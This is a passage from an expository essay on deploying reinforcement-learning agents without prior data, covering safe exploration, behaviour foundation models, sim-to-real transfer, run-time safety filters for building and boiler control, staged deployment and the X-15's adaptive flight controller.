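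*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a safety guarantee for every policy the agent uses to explore. The agent changes its policy in steps small enough that no update uses up more than half of a conservative estimate of its safety margin. The starting policy must therefore already be safe by some margin. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates. For 1,000 updates and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, this is 99 per cent. To keep the same probability over 10,000 updates, $\delta$ would have to be ten times smaller, which generally means collecting more samples before each update.

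These results are advances because they let agents improve their policies without giving up safety. But with either approach, an agent must start with a safe policy or risk violations while it looks for one.

### When some harm is acceptable

People accept small risks all the time, and this standard is too strict when someone can repair the damage with limited loss. In the example with the untried action, suppose the accident stops all reward for only ten steps. An agent that tries the action immediately loses nothing in the good world and 5 points in the bad one, however long the run. The accident is no longer a trap, so ordinary trial and error works.

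Insurance can do the same for an expensive accident. In the earlier office example, the agent saves about $4,700 a year. If exploration adds a 1 per cent chance of a burst pipe that costs $50,000 to repair, the expected loss is $500. The owner could pay an insurer somewhat more than that and still save money.

Insurance only works if the insurer can estimate the 1 per cent risk of an accident, which is hard when the agent has no record in the building. It also helps if accidents in different buildings are independent. Suppose 10,000 offices install the same agent. If each has a separate 1 per cent risk, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $5 million. But if the agent has a fault that appears in the first hard frost, one cold night could produce 10,000 claims, or $500 million.

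Somebody also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Designers often do this by limiting the average amount of violation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) criticises limits above zero for encoding an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". In its simulated tasks, the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress ranges from well below 1 to around 17 on the hardest navigation problems. A designer who sets the limit so that the agent can learn is therefore not measuring what the people affected would tolerate.

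Money can't make up for a death, and an owner can't accept a risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. The argument therefore fails for an agent that explores on a hospital ventilator, and it is weaker for one that controls the heating in a block of flats where a frail tenant depends on it. The argument is reasonable for an office that is empty at night and whose owner pays for repairs, as long as the worst possible accident is a flooded floor.

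## Can data from elsewhere stand in for data from the new environment?

An agent with no experience of frost could learn about it from data collected in buildings that have been through it. Such data are more useful the more closely their source resembles the target environment. Recordings of the target itself, made for some other purpose, come closest. Simulations with varied physics are further away, and a general model trained on text and games is further still.

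### One environment, any reward

A behaviour foundation model learns from transitions without rewards. It is designed for cases like a building owner who has years of logs and wants an agent that can pursue whatever aim the managers choose next. It needs recordings from the target environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of starting with none, but some of the newest methods for moving between environments build on it.

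The model separates where a policy leads from how desirable each place is. A policy's successor measure is the discounted time it will spend in each future state, given the current state and the next action. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the discounted hours add up to 10. Suppose the heater is off now and the agent then follows a certain policy, under which the house will be cold for 3 of those hours, comfortable for 6 and too hot for 1. If each cold hour costs 5 points and nothing else counts, the return is −15. If each comfortable hour earns 1 point instead, it is 6. The same three numbers are enough to evaluate either reward:

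$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

Here $M^\pi$ is the successor measure and $Q_r^\pi$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

A complete table of these numbers would be enormous. For 1,000 states and two actions it has 2 million entries, and every policy needs its own table. The forward-backward method, which Jeen uses throughout his chapters on pre-trained agents, approximates each entry by multiplying two short lists of numbers together:

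$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The backward network $B$ summarises how the agent can reach $s'$. The term $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the data. If each output of $F$ and $B$ is a list of 50 numbers, 150,000 numbers replace the 2 million. The task vector $z$, also 50 numbers long, selects one policy from a continuous family.

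During pre-training, the agent draws task vectors at random. For each one, it trains the two networks on recorded transitions and trains the policy to choose the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Substituting the second formula into the first shows which vector fits a given reward:

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right].$$

To turn a new reward into a policy, the agent therefore needs only a sample of states, typically up to 10,000, labelled with their rewards. It multiplies each state's backward list by that state's reward and averages the results.

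For example, $B$ might be (−1, 0.5) for a house at 17 degrees and (1, 0.5) for one at 20, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. If the two states are equally common, the task vector is (0.5, 0.25). If the forward network gives (2, 1) for switching the heater on and (−1, 1) for leaving it off, the two actions score 1.25 and −0.25. The agent therefore switches the heater on, without any training or planning after it receives the reward.

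Jeen says the early models performed about 80 per cent as well as agents trained on a single task. Touati and colleagues reported 85 per cent with large and varied datasets, while Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) measured 80 per cent with much smaller ones in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*. These figures describe the first generation of models, and researchers have since improved several parts of the method.

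### Finding the right task vector

The step from reward to task vector is one weak point. Behaviour foundation models usually describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and choose the task vector $z$ by least squares, so that $\phi(s)^\top z$ is as close as possible to the true reward over all the recorded states. (The average above is a special case.) Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* why this can fail when good states are rare. If 10 of 1,000 recorded states earn 1 point and the rest earn nothing, a vector that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.01, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer any state over another.

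Tu and colleagues prove that the return lost by using approximate rewards is at most

$$\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\cdot\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\Delta M$ is the difference between where the agent's policy goes and where the best policy goes, and $\Delta r$ is the error in the rewards. An agent with the wrong rewards therefore loses nothing as long as it goes to the right places. Their method starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states, without letting the predictions move far. It improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in one set of simulated control problems and 42 of 45 in another, all with rewards that vary from step to step. In simulated mazes the results were more mixed. With the forward-backward method, the success rate rose from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent on one dataset and fell from 51.5 to 45.7 on another.

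A task vector can also select a policy that relies on states and actions the data hardly cover. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a policy would visit each state and action with how often they occur in the data. If a policy would spend 20 per cent of its time in states and actions that make up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 20, and the estimate of its return depends heavily on a few records. The method searches for a task vector with a high estimated return and penalises ratios far from 1. It needs no retraining and no further contact with the environment.

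Both papers report gains over other behaviour foundation models, not single-task agents, so neither gives a figure comparable to the earlier 80%.

These methods also assume that someone can label recorded states with rewards. This is impossible if the reward comes from electricity prices that nobody knows yet, or from occupants who complain only when they are cold. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026), the agent has to find the task vector by acting. At each step it fits a vector $\hat Z_t$ to the rewards so far, then chooses

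$$Z_t=\arg\max_z\ \psi(S_t,z)\cdot\hat Z_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\lVert\psi(S_t,z)\rVert_{V_t^{-1}},$$

where $\psi(S_t,z)$ contains the features that policy $z$ is expected to encounter from the current state $S_t$, and $V_t$ records which features the agent has already seen. The first term favours policies that look rewarding, and the second favours policies that lead to unfamiliar features. If the features simply mark regions of a map, $V_t$ counts visits. A region the agent has visited 25 times then has a fifth of the uncertainty of one it has visited once. The weight $\beta_t$ falls to zero as the agent moves from exploring to collecting reward.

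Bagot and colleagues tested this on a 9-by-9 grid. With noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after 100 to 150 steps. An agent that walked through each of the 81 squares once would have found the rewards in fewer steps, though with only one noisy reading of each. Their agent also had a policy family trained on the same grid, and they had tuned the schedule for $\beta_t$. The method fails if the features can't represent the reward. Bagot and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and plan to try harder environments next.

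The agent on the grid has to learn the reward but not how its environment responds, which is the reverse of the problem facing Jeen's building agent, PEARL. An agent that started with neither the reward nor the dynamics would have to learn the dynamics before it could use a task vector.

### Logs that leave things out

The first behaviour foundation models learned from millions of transitions that other agents had collected by exploring widely. Jeen and colleagues tested how such models perform with less data and less variety. They cut each dataset to 100,000 transitions, which would still take almost two years to collect in a building at one every ten minutes.

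The agents failed because they overvalued actions missing from the data. To estimate the value of an action, an agent adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action at the next step. If the data doesn't include some of those next actions, it can't correct the agent's estimates of them, and taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. For example, if ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. The agent then uses this inflated estimate to value the previous state, which spreads the error. In Jeen and colleagues' experiments, the predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, while the agents' actual returns were low.

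Their remedy is to add a penalty during training. In simplified form, it is

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\left[\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a),z}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top z\right]\right),$$

where the second average covers only actions in the data. The first term lowers the highest values the agent currently predicts, the second raises the values of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers already used this "conservative" approach for agents with one task. Jeen and colleagues apply it to randomly drawn task vectors, so that it covers the whole family of policies. A second version lowers the predicted chance that an unrecorded action will lead to any particular state.

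One experiment demonstrated the effect in a maze, using data from which every move to the left had been deleted. The remaining moves still contained a route to each of two goals. The ordinary agent reached neither goal because it overvalued the missing moves, while the conservative agent reached both.

They then tested the methods on 17 simulated tasks, including walking, moving through a maze and reaching with a robot arm. The table shows average scores.

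| Training data | Ordinary agent | Conservative about reaching states | Conservative about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full dataset from an agent that sought novelty | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full dataset from random actions | 111 | 133 | 131 |

With small datasets, conservative value estimates raised the score by about half. The conservative agent scored 20 per cent more than one trained on each task separately, although it had to prepare for all the tasks without seeing their rewards. With full datasets, conservatism made little difference except where the data came from random actions. How the data were collected mattered more, as it had for Lazic and colleagues in their data centre. The agent without conservatism scored 3.5 times as much when trained on data collected by the novelty-seeking agent as when trained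 on data from random actions.

A real building's records come from a controller pursuing one aim, so another of Jeen and colleagues' tests is more relevant. They trained agents on data from controllers trying to make simulated bodies walk or run, and tested them on the same task. The ordinary behaviour foundation model reached only 10 per cent of the single-task agent's performance. The better conservative version did 6.8 times as well, which is still only about two-thirds of the single-task agent's performance. An owner with ordinary logs and one fixed aim would probably do better with a single-task agent.

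Conservatism also can't help an agent that has no data, because it works by favouring recorded actions over unrecorded ones, and no actions have been recorded when the agent is first switched on.

Jeen tested whether weak pre-trained models improve with further training in the environment. He reports that none of the methods consistently performed better after 250,000 further steps than at the start. For a building with ten-minute steps, that is almost five years. In a related test, he pre-trained models on 100,000 transitions from random actions and then trained them on a much better dataset. They did no better than models trained on the better data from scratch. These results suggest that this kind of pre-training doesn't yet help later learning much. They don't rule out improvement during operation in general, since PEARL improves by refitting its dynamics model every day.

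Faulty sensors cause a different problem. Jeen added random noise to every measurement in one set of tests, and in another he replaced the measurements with zeros on a fifth of the steps. Bad measurements in the forward network lead to wrong estimates of the agent's state and of where its actions will lead. In the backward network, they attach the reward to the wrong states, so the agent infers the wrong task. To address both errors, Jeen gives each network a memory of recent observations and actions. If a thermometer reads 20, 20, 0 and 20 degrees, the 0 is almost certainly a fault, but the agent can't detect it from that reading alone.

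### Practising in many simulated environments

Each building has its own dynamics, so an agent that can pursue any reward in one building can't necessarily do so in another that nobody has recorded. A common solution is domain randomisation, in which the agent trains in many versions of a simulator. For a robot arm, the versions might differ in the arm's mass, length and friction. If the range is wide enough, the real arm should look to the agent like another version.

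In the crude house model, practice can teach the agent when to start heating each house, but not which house it is in. In one example, it is 10 degrees outside and 15 inside, and the house must reach 19 by seven in the morning. If the house loses 5 per cent of its excess warmth each hour and its heater adds 3 degrees an hour, the agent has to start two hours before. If the house loses 15 per cent and its heater adds 2 degrees, the agent has to start five hours before. Even after practising in both, an agent that can't tell them apart must either waste energy in the first house or be late in the second.

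An agent with a memory can do better, because it can tell the two apart after one hour with the heater off and one with it on. Researchers therefore often train a second network to infer the simulator's hidden settings from recent transitions and pass them to the policy. Jeen describes Rapid Motor Adaptation, a system for walking robots that combines this method with domain randomisation and can cope with changes as severe as broken joints and legs. In another project, researchers trained a humanoid hand entirely in simulation to solve Rubik's cubes from starting positions it had not seen.

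These successes depend on a simulator that is close to reality. If the simulator doesn't model sunlight, randomising heat loss and heater strength won't produce a house warmed by the afternoon sun. Widening the ranges helps only with differences that someone thought to include, and if the ranges are too wide, the agent spends training time on houses that couldn't exist. Some researchers vary recorded transitions instead of the simulator, for example by multiplying the measurements by random factors. According to Jeen, nobody has found a general method for choosing how large those factors should be.

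Jeen tested whether behaviour foundation models with memory can work under new dynamics. He trained them on simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tested them at the normal values, which are within the training range, and at twice the normal values, which are outside it. The second test matters more for an unfamiliar building, because nobody can be sure that its dynamics fall within the range of the buildings in a training set.

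*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much behaviour foundation models lose when they train on several environments at once. In its simplest test, an agent moves around a grid whose squares change places from one environment to the next. The models adapted to new rewards when the grid stayed the same, but their performance collapsed as soon as training included several grids. They could not tell the grids apart, so they learned a compromise that suited none of them.

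Grigsby and colleagues added a network that estimates which environment the agent is in from its recent history. The network is trained to predict which action led from one state to the next, and to predict a compressed description of the next state, so nobody has to label the environments. They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The table shows the average error in the robot's joint positions, where lower is better.

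| Training | Familiar conditions | Conditions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with the history network | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training made the robot perform worse in familiar conditions, and the history network recovered about 70 per cent of that loss. Outside the training range, varied training reduced the error by 22 per cent, and the history network reduced it by a further 4 per cent. Even so, the error remained well above its level in familiar conditions.

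The full method, MetaBFM, combines this network with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent can follow the rewards it receives, infer a task vector from them, or explore. In one experiment, it trained on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, motors and ground friction, and was rewarded only for walking forwards. Grigsby and colleagues then tested it on unfamiliar walkers and rewarded new behaviour, such as walking backwards or crouching. An ordinary meta-learning agent could not follow the new rewards, while MetaBFM kept improving over repeated attempts.

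MetaBFM needed many episodes, though. In a navigation task with goals in a part of the map excluded from training, it was still improving after 20 episodes, and Grigsby and colleagues let the walkers run for 30. Each episode started afresh. A building that runs continuously has no such episodes, and if each winter counted as one, collecting that many would take decades.

The method also failed on the largest change, from 45 training tasks with a simulated robot arm to five new manipulation tasks. It did about as well as ordinary meta-learning on the training tasks, but neither its reward-following mode nor its task-vector mode generalised to the new ones. It did adapt when Grigsby and colleagues asked it only to move the arm to a hidden target that it had been able to reach while exploring. Together with the walker results, this suggests that the agent can recombine movements it has practised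 in moderately different environments, but can't yet make up for experience missing from its training.

### General models in unfamiliar worlds

A larger and more varied training set might fill those gaps. Jeen describes Gato, a single network trained on billions of pieces of data from hundreds of environments, which could carry out robotics tasks, play Atari games and hold a conversation. Knowledge can even transfer between seemingly unrelated areas. In one project he cites, pre-training on Wikipedia articles improved a network's performance on Atari games.

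Language models could in principle control a building in a similar way. An engineer would describe the building and its aims in words, send the model the latest measurements every ten minutes and pass its answer to the thermostats. The model could supply knowledge that an agent without data lacks. For example, its training data includes the fact that freezing water can burst pipes, so it wouldn't have to learn this by trial and error. But general text doesn't include how fast this particular building loses heat or whether one of its valves is wired backwards. The model would still have to get this information from experiments or from a person.

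A convincing trial would have to separate general knowledge from control skill. An engineer who knows as much about heating as the model could write a better thermostat schedule in an afternoon, and that schedule would reduce energy use in many buildings. The model would need to beat that schedule as well as the building's old controller. Researchers could alternate the controllers daily, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling plants.

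Games are a cheaper way to test whether a general model can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments, all solvable by people, in which the player has to work out the rules.

Even a perfect score in such games wouldn't show that a model can control a physical system safely, because a game can be restarted. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake in half its attempts. With ten attempts, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even if it learns nothing from its failures. In a building with a trap, it has only one attempt and a 50 per cent chance of getting trapped. Losing a game on purpose can also be a sensible way to learn its rules, so a model that does well in games may have learned to fail deliberately, which would be dangerous when controlling a boiler.

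Games are also easier than real-world control in other ways. A game displays its state exactly and keeps the same rules throughout, whereas a building's sensors drift and its equipment wears out. A turn-based game also waits while the model computes its next move. That makes little difference for heating, where ten minutes is plenty of time, but it would for a car. A test of safe control would have to allow only one run, count every violation from the first action and include some mistakes that the agent can't undo.

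### Will simulators ever be good enough?

If people could simulate any environment accurately, an agent would rarely have to start without prior data. In the final chapter of his thesis, Jeen contrasts two hypotheses about whether this will happen. The big world hypothesis, which he attributes to Javed and Sutton, is that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. The platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that deep neural networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

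The first view implies that an agent must keep learning after it is switched on, however much it has practised. Buildings offer some support for this, because people open windows and hold meetings for reasons unrelated to heat, and a simulator would have to model those people to predict what they do. The second view implies that pre-training will leave less and less to learn, as networks trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way. The transfer from Wikipedia to Atari fits that view, though it falls far short of an accurate simulation of either.

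The two hypotheses conflict less over a single building than they seem to. A shared model of reality would contain the laws of heat flow and the typical behaviour of office workers, but not the position of a stuck damper on the third floor. Even a perfect physics engine needs measurements from a building to simulate it. But a shared model could reduce the number of unknowns. An agent that knew how heat moves along a row of ten rooms needed four transitions instead of 20. A good general model could achieve a similar reduction in much more complicated systems, and the agent would use its first hours to find the few numbers specific to the building.

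The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on the system. The example house loses a tenth of its excess warmth every hour, so old errors fade. A simulator that adds an error of 0.05 degrees each hour will never be off by more than half a degree. The balancing robot's tilt grows by a fifth at every step when the motor is off, and errors grow with it. After 20 steps, the total error is 187 times the error from a single step. Frequent measurements let a controller correct some of this error, but the robot's controller has much less room for mistakes than the house's. A simulator could therefore be good enough for many buildings long before it is good enough for an unstable machine, whichever hypothesis is right about the world as a whole.

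An agent can still fall into a trap even when errors fade. A simulator can predict a year of room temperatures to within half a degree without modelling the pipes. An agent trained in it would not learn that pipes can burst in a freeze, and because it would perform well in mild weather, its owner would have no warning.

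## What would justify switching such an agent on?

An agent that has never experienced a hard frost can still run a building's heating if a separate component protects the pipes by monitoring the system as it runs and restricting what the agent may do. Engineers call this run-time assurance. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing and verification before deployment are not enough, because a learning controller will meet situations that nobody anticipated. With the extra component, the agent can still make wrong decisions, but it is free to act only while the conditions for doing so safely are met.

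Every safeguard of this kind relies on advance knowledge of the system, and each fails in a different way if that knowledge is wrong.

### Limits and fallback controllers

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on each action, such as a thermostat range of 16 to 26 degrees. Someone has to know a range in which every setting is safe, in all weather and for any length of time, and often no such range exists. A heater can stay off for a week in July, but a week off in January could burst the pipes, and a limit strict enough for January would waste energy in July. If the range is too wide, the limit won't prevent harm or warn anyone about it.

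The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted with a simple, trusted one, and adds a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In an office, the high-performance controller could be the learning agent, the trusted one the existing thermostats, and the monitor a short program that compares room temperatures with a limit. Some fighter aircraft have a similar arrangement to stop them from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the aircraft's backup as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

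The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose it is 15 degrees below zero outside, the example house must stay above 5 degrees, and the monitor checks once an hour. In the crude house model, a house at temperature $T$ falls to $0.9T-1.5$ after an hour without heating, so the monitor must switch whenever $T$ is below about 7.2 degrees. An engineer who thought the house lost heat half as fast would set the threshold at 6.1 degrees, and the house could drop to 4 degrees before the next check.

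The backup has limits too. To hold the house at 5 degrees in this weather, the heater must add 2 degrees an hour. If it adds only 1.8, the house eventually settles at 3 degrees, however early the monitor switches. So designers traditionally certify the backup in advance for a particular region of safe operation, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty, because it requires a clear separation between safe and unsafe states.

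In the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a learning agent would be shut out after its first mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the monitor return control to the neural controller, which is retrained while the system runs. The method was tested on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, among other systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance by checking its commands at run time. In one case study, F-16 aircraft flown by neural network controllers provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. Such checks presumably still need a reliable model of how the aircraft will move, so they require trust in that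 model instead of in the backup controller.

### Shields and safety filters

A shield blocks individual actions. Its designers write a rule that the system must never break and a simplified model of the environment with a limited number of states. A program then works backwards from the states that break the rule to find every action that could lead to one.

Suppose a pipe can be warm, cool, near freezing or frozen, and drops by at most one level an hour when the heater is off. With the heater on, a warm or cool pipe doesn't get colder, but a pipe that is near freezing may still freeze, because heat takes time to reach the outer wall. The shield must therefore keep the pipe from getting near freezing. It forces the heater on when the pipe is cool and leaves the choice to the agent when the pipe is warm. If the pipe can actually drop two levels in an hour on a windy night, the shield will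 still let the agent switch the heater off while the pipe is warm, and within an hour the pipe could be near freezing, when turning the heater on may not prevent it from freezing.

The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, which makes it suitable for an agent that keeps changing. The shield improved learning in most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and no shielded agent did worse than an unshielded one. The paper also argues that a model of the environment is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state.

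A control barrier function is a formula $h(x)$ that measures how much safety margin is left in state $x$. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. At each step, a filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,h(x_t),$$

so that no step uses up more than a share $\lambda$ of the remaining margin. If water must stay below 80 degrees and $\lambda$ is 0.25, water at 60 degrees may warm by up to 5 degrees in the next step, and water at 76 degrees by only 1. The filter therefore intervenes gradually, whereas Simplex switches all at once.

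The designer needs a formula that leaves at least one permitted action in every safe state, and a model that predicts the next state. The formula is obvious for water temperature but not for a building with dozens of interacting measurements. With the wrong formula, the system can reach a state where no available action is permitted.

A predictive safety filter looks for an emergency plan instead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets this out as an optimisation problem. When the agent proposes an action $u_L$, the filter solves

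$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_L-u_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S.$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics model, $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and actions, and $S$ is a set of states in which a trusted controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter searches for a plan that stays within the limits for $N$ steps and ends in $S$. If the agent's action can be the first step of such a plan, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as possible. If no full-length plan exists, the filter searches for a shorter one that ends when the last full-length plan would have ended. At that point, the trusted controller takes over.

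This gives the agent a lot of freedom, because it can go anywhere it can still get back from, but it also demands the most knowledge. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. It adds a second planning problem that steers the system back to where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it lets the system exceed its limits temporarily, at a penalty. The method is useful when a room has become too hot, but not when the damage is something the controller can't undo, such as a burst pipe.

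### A filter with one wrong number

Suppose a boiler heats water that must never exceed 80 degrees. Each minute, the agent proposes to run the boiler or leave it off, and a filter checks the proposal. The boiler's power is 21 kilowatts and the heating circuit holds 100 kilograms of water. Since it takes 4,200 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, the boiler can warm the water in one minute by at most

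$$\frac{21{,}000\times 60}{100\times 4{,}200}=3\ \text{degrees}.$$

After the boiler switches off, its hot metal can warm the water by another degree. The filter therefore lets the boiler run only if the water is at 76 degrees or below (76 + 3 + 1 = 80).

Now a caretaker closes a valve, leaving only 60 kilograms of water in circulation. The same heat warms this water by 5 degrees a minute, and the hot metal adds another 1.7 degrees after the boiler stops. The filter allows five one-minute steps, which heat the water from 56 to 81 degrees. It then blocks the boiler, but the leftover heat raises the water to 82.7 degrees. With the right numbers, the filter would have blocked the boiler above 73.3 degrees, which would have prevented the last step, from 76 to 81.

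A better filter would compare its predictions with the thermometer readings. The first rise, from 56 to 61 degrees, was larger than the supposed maximum rise, so the filter could have stopped the boiler then. But if the caretaker closes the valve when the water is at 76 degrees, the filter gets no warning before the accident.

The engineer could also choose a very cautious bound. If the filter were set to assume that water could warm by 10 degrees a minute, with another 4 degrees from the metal, it would stop the boiler above 66 degrees. This would keep the water within its limit. But the building might need 70-degree water on a freezing day, and the filter would then create a frost risk, which its rules didn't cover.

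Someone could calculate the original bound from the boiler's label and a drawing of the pipes, without any data from the building. An agent without prior data can therefore have a strong safeguard if people know the equipment well enough to write one. But the safeguard can't protect against a hazard that nobody listed or a closed valve that nobody noticed.

If people don't know how the equipment behaves, the filter has to learn its model from data, and on the first day it has no more data than the agent. Luo and colleagues' filter in the two cooling plants relied on months of logs. The safeguards that allow an agent the most freedom need an accurate dynamics model, which an agent without prior data lacks. Safeguards that need less knowledge, such as narrow limits and existing thermostats, protect the building mainly by preventing the agent from doing much. The agent can widen its limits as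 it learns, but only from a starting range that someone already knows to be safe.

### Starting in stages

An owner can supply some of this knowledge by introducing the agent gradually. The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries. The agencies advise operators to test an AI system on separate equipment first, limit its active control of machinery unless a person is involved, and keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control. One of their examples is a system that reads plant data and recommends maintenance but can't change any settings.

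For a building agent, a cautious start could have four stages.

1. The agent observes. It reads the sensors and predicts what will happen but changes nothing.
2. The agent advises. It suggests settings, and the building's manager decides whether to use them.
3. The agent acts within narrow limits, such as half a degree either side of the usual thermostat setting.
4. The owner widens the limits in steps, as long as the agent's predictions have been accurate at the edge of the current range.

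The transitions recorded in the first stage are prior data, so an agent that starts this way no longer meets the condition that Jeen set for his agent, PEARL. The owner is solving a safer version of the problem instead of the most ambitious one.

Observation can reveal broken sensors, the usual range of temperatures and how fast the building cools overnight. Lazic et al. and Luo et al. found that it shows little about what the controls do. The agent starts to learn about the controls in the second stage, when the manager follows a suggestion that the old controller would never have made.

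The manager can't assess a new suggestion every ten minutes, or 144 a day. But in Goldfeder and colleagues' simulations, a schedule averaged over eight hours did almost as well as the agent, so three suggestions a day might be enough.

Narrow limits slow down the third stage, because the effects of small changes are harder to distinguish from noise. If the agent changes a thermostat by half a degree instead of 2 degrees, it needs 16 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, so learning that would have taken three hours takes two days. That delay is minor in a building, but it would matter more for a machine that costs thousands of dollars an hour to run.

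The owner also needs a rule for returning control to a conventional system. CISA and the other agencies recommend deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger this. The limits should also narrow again whenever the weather gets colder than anything in the agent's records, because two good weeks in October are no evidence of how the agent will perform in January.

Six weeks of this would postpone most of the benefit. If the agent eventually saves the office in the earlier example $13 a day, the delay costs about $550, much less than a burst pipe would cost.

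Human supervision also has weaknesses. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms tire and distract operators, that people who rely on automation lose the skill to work without it, and that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also recommend checking AI output against other sensors. If the agent, the filter and the manager all rely on the same thermometer, a fault in it can defeat all three layers of protection.

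### Why a changing controller is hard to certify

If inspectors watch a controller for 300 days without an accident, they can be 95 per cent confident that its risk of an accident is below 1 per cent a day. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a day, they would need about 30,000 days without an accident, or 82 years. They could collect those days in a month by watching 1,000 identical controllers.

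PEARL retrains its networks every day, so each version of the controller runs for only one day in one building. Inspectors who add up days of operation are therefore combining records from different controllers. A test covers only the version tested, which will have been replaced by the time the results are available.

The manufacturer could freeze the agent after a learning period, test it and install updates only after further tests. This works, but the agent can't adapt to a new season or a worn-out pump until the next update. The manufacturer could also test the learning procedure itself in hundreds of simulated buildings. CISA and its partners recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, but someone who installs an agent because their building has no simulator can't do this for that building.

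The third possibility is to certify only the parts that don't change. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a school of thought that puts most of the verification work into the backup controller, the monitor and the switching rule. If these keep the system safe whatever the agent does, inspectors don't need to examine the agent. This seems the most promising approach for an agent that learns in service, but the fixed parts must cover every hazard the agent can cause.

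### The last flight of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. It went from thick air to the edge of space and back within minutes. In thick air, a small movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply, but near the top of the climb the same movement did almost nothing. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adapted to these changes by itself.

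The controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot wanted and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain determined how far they moved for a given difference. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, which showed that the aircraft was on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. It used a separate gain for each of the three axes of rotation.

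This was much simpler than a modern learning agent, but it had a similar attraction. According to NASA, one advantage was that designers didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Across 65 flights, the system was reliable, and it handled reentry better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft. It also compensated for failed electronic components, usually without the pilot noticing.

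The engineers also knew its faults. Electrical noise and the pilot's commands could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and the gain could stay too high for too long as the aircraft came back into thicker air. The surfaces could move at most 26 degrees per second. An oscillation of 5 degrees either way, once a second, would require a peak speed of 31 degrees per second, so the surfaces would fall behind the commands and make the oscillation worse. The same surfaces controlled pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so when pitch used all their movement, none was left for roll. NASA describes two flights on which the pilot briefly lost roll control for this reason.

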